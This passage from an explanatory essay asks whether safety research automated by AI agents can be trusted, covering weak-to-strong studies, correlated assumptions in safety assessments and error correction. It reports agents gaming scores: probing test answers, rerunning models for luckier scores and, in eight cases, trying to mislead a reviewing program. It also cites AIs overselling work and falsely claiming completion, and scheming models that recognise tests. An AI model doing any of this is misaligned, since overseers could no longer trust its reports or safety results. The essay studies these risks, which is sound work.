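These results support the second premise for questions whose answers somebody knew. Human mistakes may be harder for a student to overcome. If a teacher mislabels a random 20% of examples, most labels for each kind of example are still right, so the student can learn the general pattern. But if the mislabeled 20% is every answer that flatters the reader, the student never sees a correct label for a flattering answer and may learn that flattery is correct.

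### Automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to AI agents. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents using Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 within five days. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

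The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a scoring service that had the right answers. People couldn't build such a service for work they can't judge, so the agents' methods would be useful for that work only if they transferred from tasks with known answers.

Some of the methods did carry over to other checkable tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but worsened results in coding. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

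The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's training systems. The score rose by half a point, which could be chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the chat task. They suspect they failed to extract the model's preferences properly and think a better attempt might succeed.

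The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others found the correct answer to a test question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

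Some shortcuts in mathematics and coding even passed tests on new kinds of problem. This is a serious objection to the second premise, because a method can succeed on new tasks for a reason that won't apply to the unchecked ones. For example, choosing the most common answer would fail on any question where most attempts contain the same mistake.

In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested more thoroughly whether gains carry over. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to make small models less prone to ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each kind, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions.

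The overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which penalises a method that does poorly on any one benchmark. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap to a perfect score on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. In the study's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the best methods scored between 26% and 96%, depending on the misbehaviour.

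For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method also improved results on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all conversations where another model tried to provoke the misbehaviour. But when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. A good record on many different tasks is therefore better evidence about a new task than an equally good record on one.

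Choosing the best of many attempts can make a record look better than it is. The agents' methods beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers. But each winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

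The improvements also had side effects that the individual checks did not catch. A method passed if it caused no statistically clear drop in general abilities. In the first version of the study, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues note that each drop was within its margin of error. But if rises and falls had been equally likely and independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would have been 1 in 1,024. The first version's summary described the methods as "preserving general capability", and the later version changed this to "largely preserving".

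In an early test closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the unfinished version had already received some safety training, and Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on the same type of audit.

### Whether systems behave the same on both

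The third premise fails if a system is careful when a program can test its work and careless otherwise. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes AI systems that oversell their work, leave out problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. They did this mostly on tasks that were larger or more difficult, were not ordinary software engineering, or were hard to check with a program.

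These are observations from use, not measured rates, and they don't show whether difficulty or the lack of a check causes the problem. In either case, a system's record on easy, checkable tasks would overstate its reliability on tasks that are harder or can't be checked. Still, the remedy depends on the cause, because giving a system smaller tasks could help if the cause is difficulty but might do little if it is the lack of a check.

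Developers could tell the two apart by giving a model tasks of similar difficulty, all with known answers, and making half of them look uncheckable. Suppose the model gets 10 of 500 wrong when the tasks look checkable and 40 of 500 wrong when they don't. The third premise would then be false for that model, and its error rate on tasks that look uncheckable would be four times what its record on the others suggests. A model that could detect which tasks were tests might still pass and then behave differently in use.

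The follow-up study shows that agents sometimes try to get around a check. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of those 39, the agent had rerun the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. The monitor may have missed other cases, though Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

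### A wrong safety assessment without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues argue that relying on automated research could lead people to release a dangerous AI even if none of the AIs doing the research tried to deceive them. In the plan they consider, AI agents help make the next generation of AI safe and assess whether it is. That generation then does the same for its successor, and people hand over more of the work each time.

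Each stage produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If each assessment independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row were all right would be about 60%.

Developers can't safely test whether a powerful model would cause a disaster by giving it a real opportunity to do so. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the powerful one. This is a fuzzy task, and people may make consistent mistakes on it. Agents trained on people's judgement will learn those mistakes, and reviewers who share them will approve the work.

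Human research has the same weakness, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find. Training favours errors that reviewers miss, similar models tend to make similar mistakes, and reviewers have more work to read.

Some AI mistakes may be unlike those people make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test could see the name and realise it was being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. The style of the text could be a subtler clue, since models can sometimes recognise who wrote something. A reviewer who knew about the file name could fix it in seconds, but might never think to check whether the wording gave the test away.

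Other errors may be impossible for people to recognise. An argument that a very capable AI is safe might depend on concepts that people don't have, or on patterns that a model has learned from more data than anyone could read. Agents may also come to design the measures that other agents try to score well on. A flaw in one of these would affect all the research that used it.

### Ten findings and one assumption

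An assessment can also be wrong even when every finding in it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, they may all fail as evidence.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that before running any tests, we put the chance that the model is scheming at 50%. A safe model passes every test. A scheming model passes half the time if the assumption behind the test is right, and every time if that assumption is wrong. Each assumption has a 20% chance of being wrong, so a scheming model has a 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 60% chance of passing any one test.

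If the ten tests rely on ten separate assumptions, a scheming model passes all of them with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If they share one assumption, the probability is

0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.2 ≈ 20%,

because a scheming model is certain to pass every test if the assumption is wrong. After the model has passed, these are the remaining chances that it is scheming:

| Tests passed | Separate assumptions | One shared assumption |
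|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 18% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 16.7% |
| 30 | 0.00002% | 16.7% |

Someone who wrongly treated the ten findings as independent would think the risk was 0.6% when it was nearly 17%. Checking the ten papers for mistakes wouldn't reveal that error, because each paper's result is correct and its stated uncertainty is accurate.

The figures can also help researchers decide what to study next. An eleventh test that relied on the same assumption would leave the risk at 16.7%, while one that relied on a separate assumption would lower it to about 11%. If someone investigated the shared assumption and became 98% sure of it, the risk would fall to about 2%.

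In real research, people may not know which assumptions the papers share. New facts can also connect papers that seemed separate. For example, many findings might depend on models being unable to interfere with their own training, and would all become doubtful if a new model learned to do it. Bowkis and colleagues note that a shorter list of key papers would be easier to combine, but if an agent chose the list, people would have to trust its judgement about which papers matter. Splitting the assessment into smaller questions doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing engineering methods for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on each other.

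### Replies to the argument

In a study that is partly a reply to Bowkis and colleagues, Chen and colleagues argue that fixing well-known kinds of misbehaviour is comparatively safe to hand over to automated researchers, because fixes are judged by benchmarks chosen in advance. The first version of the study referred to "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human", but the later version drops that phrase. The new wording is more accurate, since people have to choose the benchmarks and decide what they measure.

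The reply works for the narrower task. If a method reduces deception on several benchmarks, on a hidden one and on a larger model, that is good reason to think it reduces that kind of deception. But someone must still decide whether passing these tests means a powerful model is safe to release, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about that judgement. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that new or rare kinds of misbehaviour have no benchmarks yet.

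Carlsmith is more hopeful because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. He also thinks that progress on empirical safety research could help with conceptual safety research. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the record of science is so reassuring, because scientists have often judged badly and relied on later work to correct them.

Their argument shows how an assessment could fail, but they don't estimate how often it would. Researchers have measured errors that models share, but the claims about unfamiliar mistakes and arguments beyond human understanding rest mainly on examples and reasoning about future systems. The point about shared assumptions applies to any body of evidence, so it doesn't depend on predictions about AI. It is a strong reason not to treat a large number of agreeing papers as proof of safety.

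### When later use exposes errors

Errors in a result often show up when other people build on it. A faulty library crashes the programs that use it, and a false lemma may lead to a contradiction. Bowkis and colleagues credit this kind of correction with much of the progress in physics, where hypotheses are relatively easy to test. They consider it less effective in psychology, where tests are less conclusive.

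Checking can also work for AI research. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, an automated laboratory that reported making dozens of new inorganic compounds. Other scientists later questioned how it had identified them. They could examine those claims because A-Lab had reported specific materials that anyone could compare with the evidence.

Many AI research systems get little correction of this kind while they work. Of the 24 systems in Ding and colleagues' survey, nine run repeated cycles of research on their own. Only one of the nine checked its results against an outside measurement within the cycle, and it predates today's language-model agents. A system without such a measurement can build many results on an early mistake before anyone else tries to use them.

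How errors are found determines whether faster research leads more work to depend on an error before someone finds it. If each use of a wrong result has a 2% chance of exposing the error, someone will find it after 50 uses on average, whether those take a year or a week. But if finding it requires a human expert who needs six months to read the paper, 60 pieces of work will depend on the result by then at 10 uses a month, and 6,000 will at 1,000 uses a month.

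Feedback also has to arrive before the error does serious harm:

| Work | What exposes an error | When the feedback comes |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma in a proof | A contradiction in later work | Usually early enough, since people can withdraw the papers |
| Forecast | The event happens or doesn't | Early enough if the decision can wait |
| Encryption method | Someone breaks it | Too late if attackers have already read the messages |
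| Judgement that a powerful AI is safe | The AI causes harm | Too late if the harm is irreversible |

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* suggests that safety research may be slower to automate than research that makes AI more capable, because some safety questions can't safely be settled by trying something and seeing what happens. Developers improving a model's programming can run its code, see it fail and try again. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay adds that capabilities work can also be judged by objective results such as revenue, and can nearly always recover from a failure.

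Developers can get some feedback earlier by first releasing a model only for tasks where mistakes do little harm. If it completes 10,000 such tasks, chosen at random, without a serious error, the rate of serious errors on similar tasks is probably below about 0.03%. Applying that figure to decisions with much higher stakes is again justified only if the new tasks are similar and the model behaves the same way on them.
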